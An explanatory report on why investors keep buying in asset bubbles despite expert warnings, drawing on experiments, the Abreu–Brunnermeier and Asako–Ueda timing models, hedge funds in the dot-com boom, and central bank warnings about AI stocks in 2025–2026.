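It is harder to say whether long-standing investors count as experienced. Traders in the standard design learn from a crash they went through an hour earlier in an identical market, but real investors may wait a decade or more for the next crash, which usually affects a different industry. Experience may also make bubbles more likely. In doctoral research described in the University of Amsterdam's *Monetary policy might be able to limit bubbles in financial markets* (2019), Myrna Hennequin found that participants who had all been through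 a bubble expected more of them, which can set off new ones. She also noted that her participants could not enter or leave the market, whereas real investors do so during a boom.

The standard design may also make warnings look more useful than they are. Unlike most shares, its asset loses value in every period and ends up worthless, and several researchers whom Weitzel and colleagues cite attribute part of the mispricing to this feature. Some students may not have noticed that the value was falling. If so, telling them that the price is too high would correct a misunderstanding of the rules that real investors do not have.

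#### When nobody knows the value

A laboratory trader who doubts a warning can check it by multiplying 24 cents by the number of dividends left, but an investor who doubts a warning about a technology company has no such calculation. An expert's opinion could matter more to that investor, who has less information, or it could matter less because the expert does not know the value either.

Experiments give some support to both possibilities. In *Reaction to Public Information in Markets*, Corgnet, Kujal and Porter made an asset's value ambiguous and released news about its dividend in stages. Prices moved in line with the news regardless of how ambiguous the value was or whether traders had experience. But news about an asset's dividend is closer to a company's results than to an opinion about its share price.

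Hennequin and Hommes tested what happens when the central bank does not know the asset's value. In one version, the interest rate responded to the gap between the price and its average so far, and the policy was less effective. This average rises during a bubble, so the longer the bubble lasts, the less overpriced the asset appears. A central bank that judges shares by their recent history faces the same problem.

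Laboratory traders also know when the market will end. Someone who sees the warning in period 3 of the standard market knows that the share will be worthless after 13 more dividends, less than 40 minutes later at three minutes a period. A trader who sells too early misses at most a few minutes of rising prices. An investor who sold after Greenspan's remark in 1996 had no such end date and looked wrong for more than five years.

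## Why investors who believe a warning may keep buying

In one of the laboratory experiments, participants who read that experts thought shares overvalued still forecast higher prices, because most of the others were doing the same. Similarly, an investor in a real market who agrees that a share is worth only half its price will still regret selling it if the price doubles before it falls. The decision depends on when other investors will sell, which experts seldom mention in their warnings.

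### Not knowing who noticed first

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) presents the standard model of this decision. In it, the share price grows faster than money in a safe account, at first because companies are doing better. At some point the fundamental value stops keeping up, but over-optimistic buyers keep pushing the price up at the same pace. Well-informed investors notice the gap one after another over, say, a year. An investor who notices in June cannot tell whether the bubble has just begun or began the previous June, in which case nearly all the others already know.

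No single investor has enough money to bring the price down. It collapses only when a certain number of informed investors have sold, and no more than that number can get out at the high price. Each of them therefore wants to sell just before the others do. At any moment, holding on pays if

chance of a crash per year × share of the price lost in a crash < growth rate − safe interest rate

Suppose a share price is growing by 20 percent a year, a safe account pays 4 percent, and a crash would cut the price by 40 percent. Holding the shares then pays as long as the chance of a crash is below 40 percent a year, or about 3.3 percent a month. At that level, the extra monthly growth of 1.33 percent equals the expected loss from a 3.33 percent chance of a 40 percent fall. An investor could fully accept a warning that shares cost two-thirds more than they are worth and still be right to keep them.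 If the warning convinced the investor that a crash would cut the price by 50 percent, the limit would drop to 32 percent a year, which might not be enough to prompt a sale.

If everyone knew the date a bubble had to end, they would all plan to sell the day before. Knowing that, they would plan to sell two days before, and so on until nobody would hold the shares at all. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, investors know how long a bubble can last but not when it began, so they cannot carry this reasoning far enough to prevent the bubble. If they notice the bubble at widely spread dates, too few of them sell in time and it lasts as long as it can, even though every informed investor has long known about it. If the dates are closer together, their selling ends the bubble sooner, but only after it has grown substantially.

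In the model, even a minor piece of news can set off a crash, because an event that all informed investors see gives them a common date on which to sell, whatever it reveals about value. A famous person's warning could work through this coordination channel. Being public may not be enough, though. In laboratory markets, newcomers produced bubbles as large as usual when they knew that a die had chosen the warning on their screens.

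### When waiting pays

Asako and Ueda simplified the model to study warnings. In their version, informed investors notice the bubble either when it begins (early-signal investors) or some time later (late-signal investors), and they don't know which group they are in. The early group is no more than half of all informed investors, but it is large enough to burst the bubble by selling.

Suppose everyone plans to sell a time T after the day they notice. Let g be the growth rate of the price, h the gap between the two groups' signals, and m the probability that an investor is early. Let the price be 1 on the day the investor notices.

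An early investor who follows the plan sells at exp(gT), along with the rest of the group. A late investor never gets the chance, because the early group sells h sooner and the price falls to what it was when the bubble began, exp(−gh). The investor could avoid this risk by selling h sooner than planned. That sale succeeds in either case, but the price is only exp(g(T − h)). Waiting therefore pays if

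m·exp(gT) + (1 − m)·exp(−gh) ≥ exp(g(T − h))

For example, suppose a share costs $100 on the day an investor notices the bubble. Its price is growing at 20 percent a year, and the groups notice the bubble a year apart. The investor thinks the probability of being in the early group is 0.48 and plans to wait 1.14 years before selling. If early, the investor sells for about $126; if late, the investor is left with a share worth $82. The average is about $103, the same amount the investor would get for certain by selling a year sooner, so 1.14 years is the longest worthwhile wait.

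Investors will hold the share after both groups know about the bubble only if T is at least as long as h. Setting T equal to h in the condition gives the lowest probability that allows this:

m = 1/(1 + exp(gh))

With growth of 20 percent and a gap of one year, the minimum is 0.45. The table shows how this minimum and the longest wait change with the growth rate, with the gap held at one year.

| Growth of the price per year | Lowest m for holding after everyone knows | Longest wait if m = 0.48 | Longest wait if m = 0.55 |
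|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.48 | 1.02 years | 1.38 years |
| 20% | 0.45 | 1.14 years | 1.58 years |
| 50% | 0.38 | 1.83 years | 3.15 years |

Waiting pays most in the fastest booms, which are also the ones that experts are most likely to warn about.

In Asako and Ueda's model, m is always below one half without a warning, because the early group is no larger than the late one. It could reach 0.55 only if something made investors more confident that they had noticed the bubble early. If a late warning did this when prices were growing by 20 percent a year, the longest wait would rise from 1.14 to 1.58 years, and the bubble could last about five months longer. These figures illustrate only the direction of the effect, because in the full model a warning affects investors differently depending on when they noticed the bubble.

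### What investors learn from the date of a warning

In this model, the date of a warning helps investors who have already noticed the bubble estimate when it began, and so whether they noticed it early or late. They learn nothing about the asset's value from the warning.

Asako and Ueda first consider a warning that always comes within a definite range of dates after the bubble begins. Suppose everyone knows that the central bank warns exactly 13 months after the start, and that one group of investors notices the bubble a year before the other. When the warning comes, investors who noticed the bubble 13 months earlier know they are early, and those who noticed it a month earlier know they are late. Late investors know that early ones would sell before them, so they sell at once. Early investors foresee this and sell too, and the bubble bursts that day.

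In fact the bubble would burst sooner. Anyone still holding the share when the warning came would get only the low price, so investors plan to sell before then, and the central bank never has to issue it. The warning also bursts the bubble if it can come either two or three gaps after the start. An investor who hears it two gaps after noticing the bubble could belong to either group, but will sell because others may know more.

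A warning that may come too early has much less power. Asako and Ueda model it as most likely to come around the start of the bubble but possible at any time, including long before. Nobody can then work out for certain which group they are in, and the warning cannot stop the bubble immediately. It only changes the odds:

odds of being early after the warning = odds before it ÷ [e × (1 − h/s)^(w/h)]

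Here e is about 2.718, s is when the investor noticed the bubble, and w is when the warning came, with both times counted in years from the start of the boom. For example, an investor who noticed in year 5 might, without a warning, put the probability of being early at 0.48. If the warning came in year 3, the probability falls to 0.40, too low to justify holding the share once everyone knows. If it came in year 4, the probability is 0.45, barely high enough. If it came in year 5, the probability rises to 0.51, and by the simple condition above the longest wait increases from 1.14 to 1.30 years.

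An early warning therefore tends to shorten the bubble, and a late one can lengthen it. Asako and Ueda show the lengthening in one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no investor would want to leave, but do not prove that it must always happen. A central bank could not shorten bubbles by always warning as soon as prices began to rise, because investors would learn that its warnings had nothing to do with when the bubble started.

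Asako and Ueda conclude that governments should worry more about false alarms than about warning late. This is hard to do, because an authority can't time a warning from the start of a bubble without knowing that there is one. A central bank that had warned after each of the 40 US industry run-ups would have been wrong almost half the time, and investors would have been right to think its warnings might be too early.

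The model also takes the dates of warnings as given and does not explain why a government would choose to issue one. It assumes that over-optimistic buyers always ignore warnings, although among laboratory traders, beginners responded most to being told that the price was too high.

### Professionals who rode bubbles

The technology boom of the late 1990s is a good test of whether informed investors behave as the model predicts, because large hedge funds had to report their US shareholdings every quarter. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds that can also bet on falling prices. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) collected reports from 53 hedge fund managers for 1998–2000 and focused on the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. In March 2000, these shares made up 31 percent of the managers' shareholdings but only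 21 percent of the whole market.

The reports did not include bets on falling prices, which might have offset these holdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked for this by comparing hedge funds' monthly returns with those of technology shares. Most types of fund gained when technology shares beat the market, so their bets against shares were not mainly bets against technology. Even funds that specialized in betting on price falls did not bet specifically against technology shares until after July 1999, and they managed only about 0.3 percent of the money in hedge funds.

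The timing of the managers' trades suggests they saw that the shares were overpriced. They owned 0.54 percent of the average technology company in the quarter before its share price peaked, and had cut this to 0.40 percent by the end of the quarter in which it peaked. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5 percentage points in the following quarter. The advantage would have been about half a point for their other Nasdaq shares and a quarter of a point for their shares on the two other main US exchanges.

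Brunnermeier and Nagel call their work a clinical study rather than a formal test, and it covers only 12 quarters. The 4.5-point advantage is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent level. These managers held only about 0.3 percent of all US shares, so their trades cannot have kept the boom going. The study is useful because it shows what some of the best-informed investors chose to do.

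Two of the largest managers both thought technology shares were overpriced but made opposite choices. Soros Fund Management, whose investments Stanley Druckenmiller ran, called the end of the internet boom too early, in the spring of 1999. In the third quarter that year it raised technology from under 20 percent to about 60 percent of its shareholdings, and its main fund attracted new money. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management stayed out. One of its funds lost about a quarter of its assets to client withdrawals in the last three months of 1999, and Robertson announced in March 2000 that he was closing the business, just as prices began to fall.

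Druckenmiller resigned a month later after heavy losses. Abreu and Brunnermeier quote his explanation, which compares the bubble to a nine-inning baseball game: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Robertson had judged the shares correctly, but his clients would not wait for prices to fall. A fund manager who acts on a warning therefore needs patient clients as well as a correct warning.

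Other big investors behaved much like the hedge funds. Griffin, Harris and colleagues (2011) found in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* that institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000, and that hedge funds were the most aggressive buyers. When prices began to fall, institutions sold heavily while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. Griffin and colleagues see this as support for Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which informed investors do not act against a bubble until they sell together.

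#### Hoare's Bank and the South Sea bubble

Shares in Britain's South Sea Company rose about tenfold within months in 1720, then collapsed. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) studied the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a small London bank. The bank bought the shares even though it thought they were overvalued, and it made a large profit.

Hoare's is in some ways a better test than the hedge funds. Temin and Voth found that the bank was free to bet against the shares and, unlike Tiger, did not have to worry about clients judging its performance. It chose not to because it could predict that other buyers would remain enthusiastic. But Hoare's is a single bank, and it may have attracted researchers' attention partly because it did so well.

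Braggion, Frehen and Jerphanion, in *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, collected every trade in the shares of three major British companies during the South Sea Bubble. Investors who had taken out loans tended to buy after prices had risen and sell after they had fallen. They also signed up for overvalued new shares and lost heavily. They may have believed in the boom, or they may have planned to sell before it ended and misjudged the timing.

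### Investors who simply disagree

Many investors may keep buying because they think the warning is wrong. *The Macroeconomics of Financial Speculation* (Simsek 2021) reviews models in which people disagree about an asset's prospects and those who expect a fall cannot easily bet on one. Suppose half of all investors think a share is worth $60 and the other half think it is worth $100. If the optimists have enough money to buy all the shares, the price will be close to $100. The pessimists sell and stay out, so everyone who owns the share thinks it is worth $100, even if it is badly overpriced.

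According to *Dotcom Mania*, a study of internet share prices from January 1998 to November 2000, investors were already betting against these shares about as heavily as they could, because there were no more to borrow and sell. Prices fell when agreements barring company insiders from selling expired and many new sellers entered the market. On this account, the bubble could burst without anyone changing their mind, because people who doubted the prices could finally sell.

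Disagreeing with a warning can also be reasonable. William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler studied US booms and crashes from 1792 to 2024 and found that booms did not reliably predict crashes, though larger gains and larger losses both became more likely (their abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*). An investor who knew this could hear an expert call shares a bubble and still decide that the chance of a large gain was worth the risk.

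#### What analysts forecast before a crash

*Bubble Beliefs* (2025), by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood, who also helped count the 40 industry run-ups, examines individual American companies whose shares soared and then crashed. As prices rose, analysts forecast exceptional earnings growth and high returns, and crashes were most likely where the forecasts were most bullish, according to the abstract in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025).

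Powell (2026), in *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger*, reports that the study includes 5,306 episodes over 43 years. In each, the share price had doubled within a year and the company was valued at more than five times its sales or its book value, which is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. The price then fell by at least half within two years.

At the peak, analysts expected the average share in this group to return 52 percent over the next year, compared with 35 percent for the market as a whole, and only 7 percent of forecasts were negative. They also expected earnings to grow by more than 30 percent a year in the long run, about twice the usual forecast. Three months before the peak, investors had sold short about 5 percent of the companies' shares, less than the market average. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. Borrowing these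 shares was expensive, though, which may have kept some sceptics out.

These figures fit disagreement better than riding, but analysts are not the investors whose decisions set the price. Many work for banks that want the companies' business, so their forecasts may be more optimistic than their real opinions. The short-selling figures would not include riders either, because riders own the shares.

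Fewer than one article in ten about these companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued". Powell concludes that widespread warnings are a reassuring sign. Owen Lamont concludes nearly the opposite, that people who have to ask whether they are in a bubble are probably in or near one. The conclusions differ partly because Stolborg and Greenwood studied single companies, while in 1999 the press talked constantly about a bubble in the whole market. Counting uses of "bubble" also misses some sceptics. Lamont admits he avoided the word in an article on the 1990s market.

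Warnings about some companies faded, as in the study's example of the internet company Yahoo, which Klement describes in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*. Talk of a bubble in Yahoo's stock intensified about a year before the stock peaked. After the crash began, the proportion of articles calling it a bubble was only about half what it had been in 1997 and 1998. Journalists may have tired of the warning because it had repeatedly seemed wrong.

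### How to tell riders from believers

An investor riding a bubble and one who thinks the price is justified both own the share and expect its price to rise over the next year. Telling them apart therefore requires evidence other than their holdings at a single date or their short-term forecasts. This weakens one common argument that investors keep buying because they disagree with warnings. *Stock Price Booms and Expected Capital Gains* shows that investors expect higher returns when shares are expensive relative to dividends, which is hard to explain if they forecast prices correctly. But investors who planned to ride a bubble would also expect a high return in the short run.

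| | Rides the bubble | Disagrees with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of fundamental value | Below the price | At or above the price |
| Long-run forecast of profits | Ordinary | Very high |
| Trading near the peak | Sells before it or soon after | Holds on or buys more |
| Likely reason to sell | A sign that others are about to sell | Evidence that profits will disappoint |

Fund managers who called AI shares a bubble in a 2025 survey may have been riding it or may already have sold. Asking investors both what they think a share is worth and what they expect its price to do can help distinguish the two groups. Asking what other investors believe also helps, because someone riding a bubble expects to find more optimistic buyers. *Speculating on Higher Order Beliefs* (Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan, 2024) uses more than twenty years of Robert Shiller's surveys, which include such questions.

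Trading records are better evidence than surveys, since people may not admit that they plan to sell to someone more gullible. The hedge funds cut their holdings before prices peaked, which suggests they were riders. The managers in mortgage securities who kept buying homes for themselves during the American housing boom look like believers.

If investors mainly try to guess what others will do, prices should move only gradually towards fundamental value after a public announcement. One study, summarized on LexBlog, found that when analysts changed their recommendations, the prices of shares owned by short-term institutions reacted more strongly at first and then drifted in the same direction for longer. During the technology bubble of 1998–2000, both effects were particularly strong in shares owned by funds that traded frequently.

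Most bubbles probably contain both kinds of investor, because riders need someone to sell to. In March 2000 the buyers were largely individuals. Riders already know that the price is too high, so a warning that adds nothing else gives them no new reason to sell, but it could still hurt them by discouraging the people they hope will buy. Evidence about profits that beginners can follow might therefore do more to end a bubble than a message aimed at professionals who already know about it.

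## Warnings about AI stocks and their effects, 2025–2026

Shares in companies that build or supply artificial intelligence began a long rise after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By August 2026 the share price of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use, had risen about 20-fold.

The ECB warned as early as 20 November 2024 that a bubble in AI stocks could burst abruptly if companies fell short of investors' optimistic expectations, according to Reuters' *ECB warns of 'bubble' in AI stocks as funds deplete cash buffers* (2024). The S&P 500 had closed at 5,917 the day before. By September 2026 it had gained 127 percent since October 2022, according to 金融界's *欧洲央行副行长拉响“泡沫警报”* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That gain puts the index at about 8,100, so an investor who sold on the ECB's first warning missed a rise of more than a third, before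 dividends.

### The warnings of autumn 2025

After a speech on 23 September 2025, someone asked Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, whether record share prices affected its decisions. He answered that the Fed did not claim to know the right price of any asset, and added that "equity prices are fairly highly valued". Colvin (2025) reports in *Back in the ’90s a Fed chief warned about ‘irrational exuberance’* that the last two words spread through the financial world within minutes.

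Powell gave no date, predicted no damage, and said that risks to financial stability were not elevated. The Fed had cut its interest rate six days earlier and cut it twice more before the end of the year. As in Tokyo in 1986, an investor who took the remark as a hint of higher rates would have been wrong.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for dangers to the British financial system, went further on 8 October. It said that "the risk of a sharp market correction has increased" and called share valuations stretched, particularly those of AI companies. American shares were about as expensive as at the peak of the technology boom when measured against average profits over the previous ten years, but much less expensive when measured against forecast profits. The five largest companies made up almost 30 percent of the S&P 500, the highest share in 50 years. The committee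 said that events such as disappointing progress in AI or a shortage of electricity for data centres could bring prices down, and it thought a fall could do material harm in Britain.

On the same day, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, compared valuations with those of the internet boom. The IMF's stability report of 14 October said that prices of shares and other risky assets were well above fundamental value, which made a disorderly fall more likely. But the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that a crash was unlikely to cause a wider financial crisis, because companies were not borrowing to pay for the AI boom.

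The ECB followed on 26 November with *Financial stability vulnerabilities remain elevated given uncertainty over geoeconomic trends* (2025), a press release about its twice-yearly review. The bank said that stretched valuations in increasingly concentrated markets raised the risk of sharp price changes.

None of these statements said when prices would fall or by how much, so they could never count as false alarms.

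### What the S&P 500 did next

The table gives the S&P 500's close on the day before each warning, then one and 20 trading days after it. Percentages show the change from the first figure.

| Warning | Day before | One day after | 20 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB, 20 November 2024 | 5,917 | 5,949 (+0.5%) | 5,867 (−0.8%) |
| Powell, 23 September 2025 | 6,694 | 6,638 (−0.8%) | 6,735 (+0.6%) |
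| Bank of England and Georgieva, 8 October 2025 | 6,715 | 6,735 (+0.3%) | 6,796 (+1.2%) |
| IMF report, 14 October 2025 | 6,655 | 6,671 (+0.2%) | 6,847 (+2.9%) |
| ECB, 26 November 2025 | 6,766 | 6,849 (+1.2%) | 6,930 (+2.4%) |

Only Powell's remark was followed by a fall by the next day's close. The fall was 0.8 percent over two days, and ordinary market noise produces a fall that large more than a quarter of the time.

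The index rose by an average of 1.3 percent over the 20 days, compared with about 0.8 percent in an ordinary month if shares gain 10 percent a year. This difference is too small to show that the warnings raised prices. The standard deviation of a 20-day change is about 4.5 percent, and the three windows that begin in September and October 2025 overlap, so the table contains fewer than five independent observations. Even if each warning had lowered the index by 2 percent, the effect would not be detectable from these figures.

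Other news also accounted for most of the price movement in some of the windows. On 10 October 2025 the S&P 500 fell 2.7 percent after President Trump threatened higher tariffs on China, which affects the figures for both Powell and the Bank of England. The only 20-day fall in the table followed the ECB's 2024 warning and came from a drop of about 3 percent on 18 December, when the Fed indicated that it would cut interest rates less than investors had hoped.

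### The warnings of 2026

Luis de Guindos, then vice-president of the ECB, told CNBC on 27 May 2026 that the risk of a correction was "elevated". Shares had just reached record highs (Briefs, *The ECB's Vice President Just Said The Risk Of A Stock Correction*, 2026). A month later, at the ECB's yearly forum in Sintra, Tobias Adrian, whose department had written the IMF's October stability report, discussed whether rising AI valuations endangered the whole financial system (Adrian, 2026, in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*).

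#### The economists' argument of 17 August

Five ECB economists published the most fully argued warning. In *The AI boom*, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) concluded that a correction was likely even if investors were valuing AI companies rationally. The post appeared on the ECB's blog, which carries the views of its staff rather than the bank's.

Their argument starts with uncertainty about growth, which can raise a share's value. The share from the start of this report will pay a $4 dividend next year, and its buyers require a return of 7 percent. If everyone knows that the dividend will grow by 3.5 percent a year, the share is worth $114. If the dividend is equally likely to grow by 2 percent or 5 percent a year, the share is worth $140, the average of $80 at the lower rate and $200 at the higher. Average growth is the same in both cases, but the higher rate adds more to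 the value than the lower rate takes away.

While the technology is small, investors can spread the risk by also owning other companies. Once the whole economy depends on it, its failure would hurt every company at once, so investors want a higher return for a risk they can no longer spread. Suppose AI succeeds, the dividend grows by 5 percent, and buyers now require an 8.5 percent return. The share is then worth $114 again, 19 percent less than before, even though the optimists were right about growth. Andersson and colleagues take this explanation from research by Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi. In the behavioural explanation, overconfident buyers push prices above fundamental value, and prices also fall afterwards, possibly more sharply.

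Andersson and colleagues do not tell anyone to sell. They write that "the exact timing is unknowable in advance", and that prices could be much higher in future even after a correction. Their historical evidence is selective. It covers the booms and busts in railways, electricity, radio and the internet but leaves out technologies whose shares rose and stayed up. Among the 40 American industries whose shares soared after 1928, about half avoided a crash in the following two years.

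Euro-area households have about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds, and may not realize how much of their savings depends on a few companies. A 30 percent fall would cost them €132 billion. Investors might then withdraw money from funds, which would have to sell shares, lowering prices further. The economists also thought that governments and central banks had less room to cushion a crash than in 2000.

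#### September and November

On 14 September ECB president Christine Lagarde said that AI valuations were very high and that a correction was entirely possible, though nobody could know when. In a podcast released the next day, Boris Vujčić, who had succeeded de Guindos, said that price-earnings ratios were at levels not seen for a long time, if ever, and that the valuations might or might not turn out to be justified.

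Press coverage changed the wording of some warnings. 金融界 called Vujčić's remarks a bubble alarm in its headline, though its quotations from the podcast do not include the word "bubble". It also reported that the ECB's economists considered a correction possible, although they had written "likely".

Vujčić gave investors much more detail on 16 November, in a speech to financiers published as ECB's *Risks and resilience in the euro area financial system* (2026). Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) quotes long passages. He said that a change in investors' view of AI could cause "an abrupt repricing in markets", withdrawals from funds and forced sales. He also said that companies were funding AI with debt hidden in off-balance-sheet structures, and that some were financing their own customers.

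For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer that has agreed to spend $10 billion on its chips. The chipmaker's sales would then rise by $10 billion of its own money. An investor who values the company at ten times its sales would value it $100 billion higher, although no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Evidence of such deals bears on fundamental value, as the information channel requires. It also updates the IMF's reassurance in 2025, when Gourinchas relied on the boom not being financed by debt.

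Vujčić also said that technology companies were listing on stock exchanges at a pace that might exceed the dot-com record, relative to the size of the American economy. Such surges have often come near market peaks. The study of internet shares discussed earlier found that prices fell when insiders became free to sell, so a wave of new shares could affect prices more than a warning about it.

The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on 18 November, said that current valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reported that worries about financing or competition from cheaper AI models could upset those expectations. According to the review, banks had little direct exposure to AI shares but could suffer through their links with funds and other lenders. Xinhua's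 *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reported that American technology companies were borrowing in euros to build data centres, which exposed European investors to AI through bonds too.

Lagarde was blunter that day at the DealBook summit. She said that valuations were too ambitious and could not escape a correction (葉, 2026, *歐洲央行總裁稱經濟展現韌性 示警AI過高估值恐面臨修正*). Two months earlier, she had said only that a correction was possible.

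The effect of these warnings on prices is even harder to measure than that of the 2025 warnings. An event study covering the 20 trading days after the economists' post of 17 August would run to 15 September, so it would count the fall in chip shares on 14 September as part of the post's effect. The windows for the November warnings do not end until mid-December. AI shares had also sold off in the first week of November, before Vujčić's speech.

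### Monday, 14 September 2026

On the day Lagarde spoke, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks companies that design and make chips, fell 5.86 percent, and the main American share indices also fell. A headline could easily have linked the falls to her remarks.

But 金融界 describes other things that were worrying investors that day. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5 percent for the first time since October 2023. Oil reached $107 a barrel amid fighting in the Middle East, and traders put the chance of a Fed rate rise that month at almost 90 percent. The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI were also in conflict with the Trump administration over their calls for the whole industry to slow down. Those calls had already caused a sell-off in technology shares and raised doubts about whether the data-centre boom would last.

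The higher bond yield alone could have caused a large fall in chip shares. If it raised the return that investors required on shares from 7 to 7.1 percent, a share with a $4 dividend growing by 3 percent a year would lose 2.4 percent of its value, falling from $100 to $97.60. A share with the same dividend growing by 5 percent a year would lose 4.8 percent, falling from $200 to $190.50, because more of its value lies in the distant future. Rising yields should therefore hit fast-growing companies hardest, so a large fall in chip shares is not by itself evidence of news about AI.

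An event study would remove only the market-wide part of the fall. The abnormal return would still combine the effects of Lagarde's remark, the developers' calls and any effect of bond yields that the general market did not share. A better model of normal returns would not separate these effects, because several pieces of news about the same industry came out that day.

The causes may be linked. Vujčić suggested in November that AI companies were competing with governments for investors' money, which could push up borrowing costs. If so, the AI boom helped raise the bond yields that then hurt AI shares.

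Lagarde's remark is the least likely of these causes to have moved chip shares that far. She sets interest rates for the euro area, not the United States, and her own economists had made a stronger case four weeks earlier. The fall was the largest one-day drop in chip shares since 1 July, so no day after the economists' post had brought one as large. Powell's remark about American shares had preceded a fall of less than 1 percent, although he ran American monetary policy.

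Researchers could get better evidence from minute-by-minute stock prices. A sharp drop in the minutes after Lagarde spoke, with bond yields steady, would be good evidence that she caused it, while a drop that started hours later would not.

### News from the AI industry

Remarks by people in the AI industry seem to have moved share prices more than central bankers' warnings did, but the cleanest comparison is with news that contained no opinion about prices. On 27 January 2025 investors feared that a cheap and capable AI model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, meant developers might need fewer expensive chips. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value that day, almost $600 billion, and the chip index fell about 9 percent.

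In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Days later the press covered a report from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that found 95 percent of organizations were getting no return from their spending on generative AI. On 19 August the Nasdaq index fell 1.5 percent, Nvidia fell 3.5 percent and the software company Palantir fell more than 9 percent.

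Many reports blamed the fall on Altman and MIT, but the timing only weakly supports this. Altman's remarks came out on Friday 15 August, and the S&P 500 hardly moved the following Monday. Investors were also nervous about Powell's upcoming speech on 22 August. When he hinted at lower interest rates, the Nasdaq regained most of the week's losses in one day. By 17 September, 20 trading days after the fall, it was at 22,261, about 3 percent higher than before the fall.

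Altman gave an opinion about prices and, at the same dinner, said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, which was good news for chipmakers. The MIT report gave some evidence, though thin, of whether AI companies' customers were making money. Its researchers relied on interviews and surveys at a limited number of organizations, and many of the projects were too new to have shown up in profits.

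The calls to slow down in September 2026 did not claim that shares were overpriced, but they threatened shares more directly than such a claim would, because Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest users of chips and data centres. Vujčić estimated in November that leading American technology companies would invest $5.5 trillion by 2030. If a slowdown cut that by a tenth, their suppliers would lose $550 billion in sales. Investors could see that this would reduce chipmakers' profits without accepting anyone's view of fair value.

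Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for a slowdown resemble Schacht's threat in Berlin in that they came from people with some control over the money behind the boom. But Schacht could cut off the banks' credit himself, while Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the whole industry to slow down, and the government opposed them. If a developer cancelled a large chip order on a day without other news, investors' reaction would be a much cleaner test.

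### What investors did

Bank of America's monthly survey of fund managers is the most widely quoted evidence on what professionals thought. In August 2025, 91 percent of the managers surveyed said American shares were overvalued, a record in data going back to 2001. Lamont mistakenly reports this as the percentage who said American shares were in a bubble. In answer to a separate question about AI shares, 41 percent said these were in a bubble, while about half disagreed.

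The mistake matters because an investor can think shares are expensive and still expect them to earn a modest profit for years. By October 2025, 54 percent of the managers did call AI shares a bubble. Yet the group's cash holdings fell to 3.8 percent of their portfolios that month, below the 4 percent that Bank of America treats as a sign of excessive optimism, and to a record low of 3.3 percent in December. These figures do not prove that the worried managers kept their AI shares, because they might have sold them and bought other shares. But the figures show that professionals as a group did not respond to the autumn's warnings by leaving the stock market.

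Investors also borrowed more. Loans from American brokers to people buying shares rose 77 percent in the 14 months after the tariff scare of spring 2025, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界. Rising share prices account for some of the increase, since investors can borrow more against a more valuable portfolio. But the loans also came to about 2 percent of the total value of American shares, which was roughly $75 trillion, or about 237 percent of yearly economic output. Greenspan had said in 2004 that the loans had never exceeded about 1.75 percent of the market.

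European savers also added to their holdings. Investment funds in the euro area have greatly increased their exposure to AI in recent years, through both shares and bonds, according to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026). Much of this money goes into funds that copy an index. Seven technology companies made up more than 35 percent of the S&P 500 in early 2026, and therefore of the funds that copied it. Savers choose such a fund once and may then pay into it every month, so most make no monthly decision that a warning could change.

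The companies' prices do not look absurd by one measure. The ten largest members of the S&P 500 accounted for 38 percent of its value and 31 percent of its profits, so investors were paying about 36 percent more for each dollar of these companies' profits than for a dollar earned by the rest of the index ((38/31) ÷ (62/69) ≈ 1.36). Investors who expected the big companies to keep growing faster could defend that premium, which may explain why so many heard the warnings and kept buying.

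### Wood and Lamont on bubble talk

Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, said in November 2025 that she was reassured that so many people feared a repeat of the technology bubble, because she remembered hardly anyone worrying during the original. A colleague added that it is hard for a bubble to exist when everybody is asking about one.

Lamont replied that Wood had the history wrong. People in London and Paris wrote poems and songs about the speculation of 1720 while it was happening. In April 1929 the *New York Times* reported a speaker's warning to businessmen that a speculative mania endangered the nation. In January 1999 it ran a headline about economists who rejected the idea of a bubble. Lamont, who was a finance professor during the technology boom, remembers constant arguments about whether shares were overpriced.

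Lamont's examples disprove Wood's claim that talk of a bubble rules one out. They do not show that such talk is strong evidence of a bubble, because they all come from bubbles. Suppose people talk about a bubble in 90 percent of real bubbles, but also in 60 percent of booms that end harmlessly. Someone who put the chance of a bubble at 30 percent before hearing the talk should then raise it only to 39 percent (0.27/(0.27 + 0.42)). Nobody has counted how often people talk about a bubble during harmless booms in the market as a whole, and Lamont acknowledges that he has not done a rigorous analysis.

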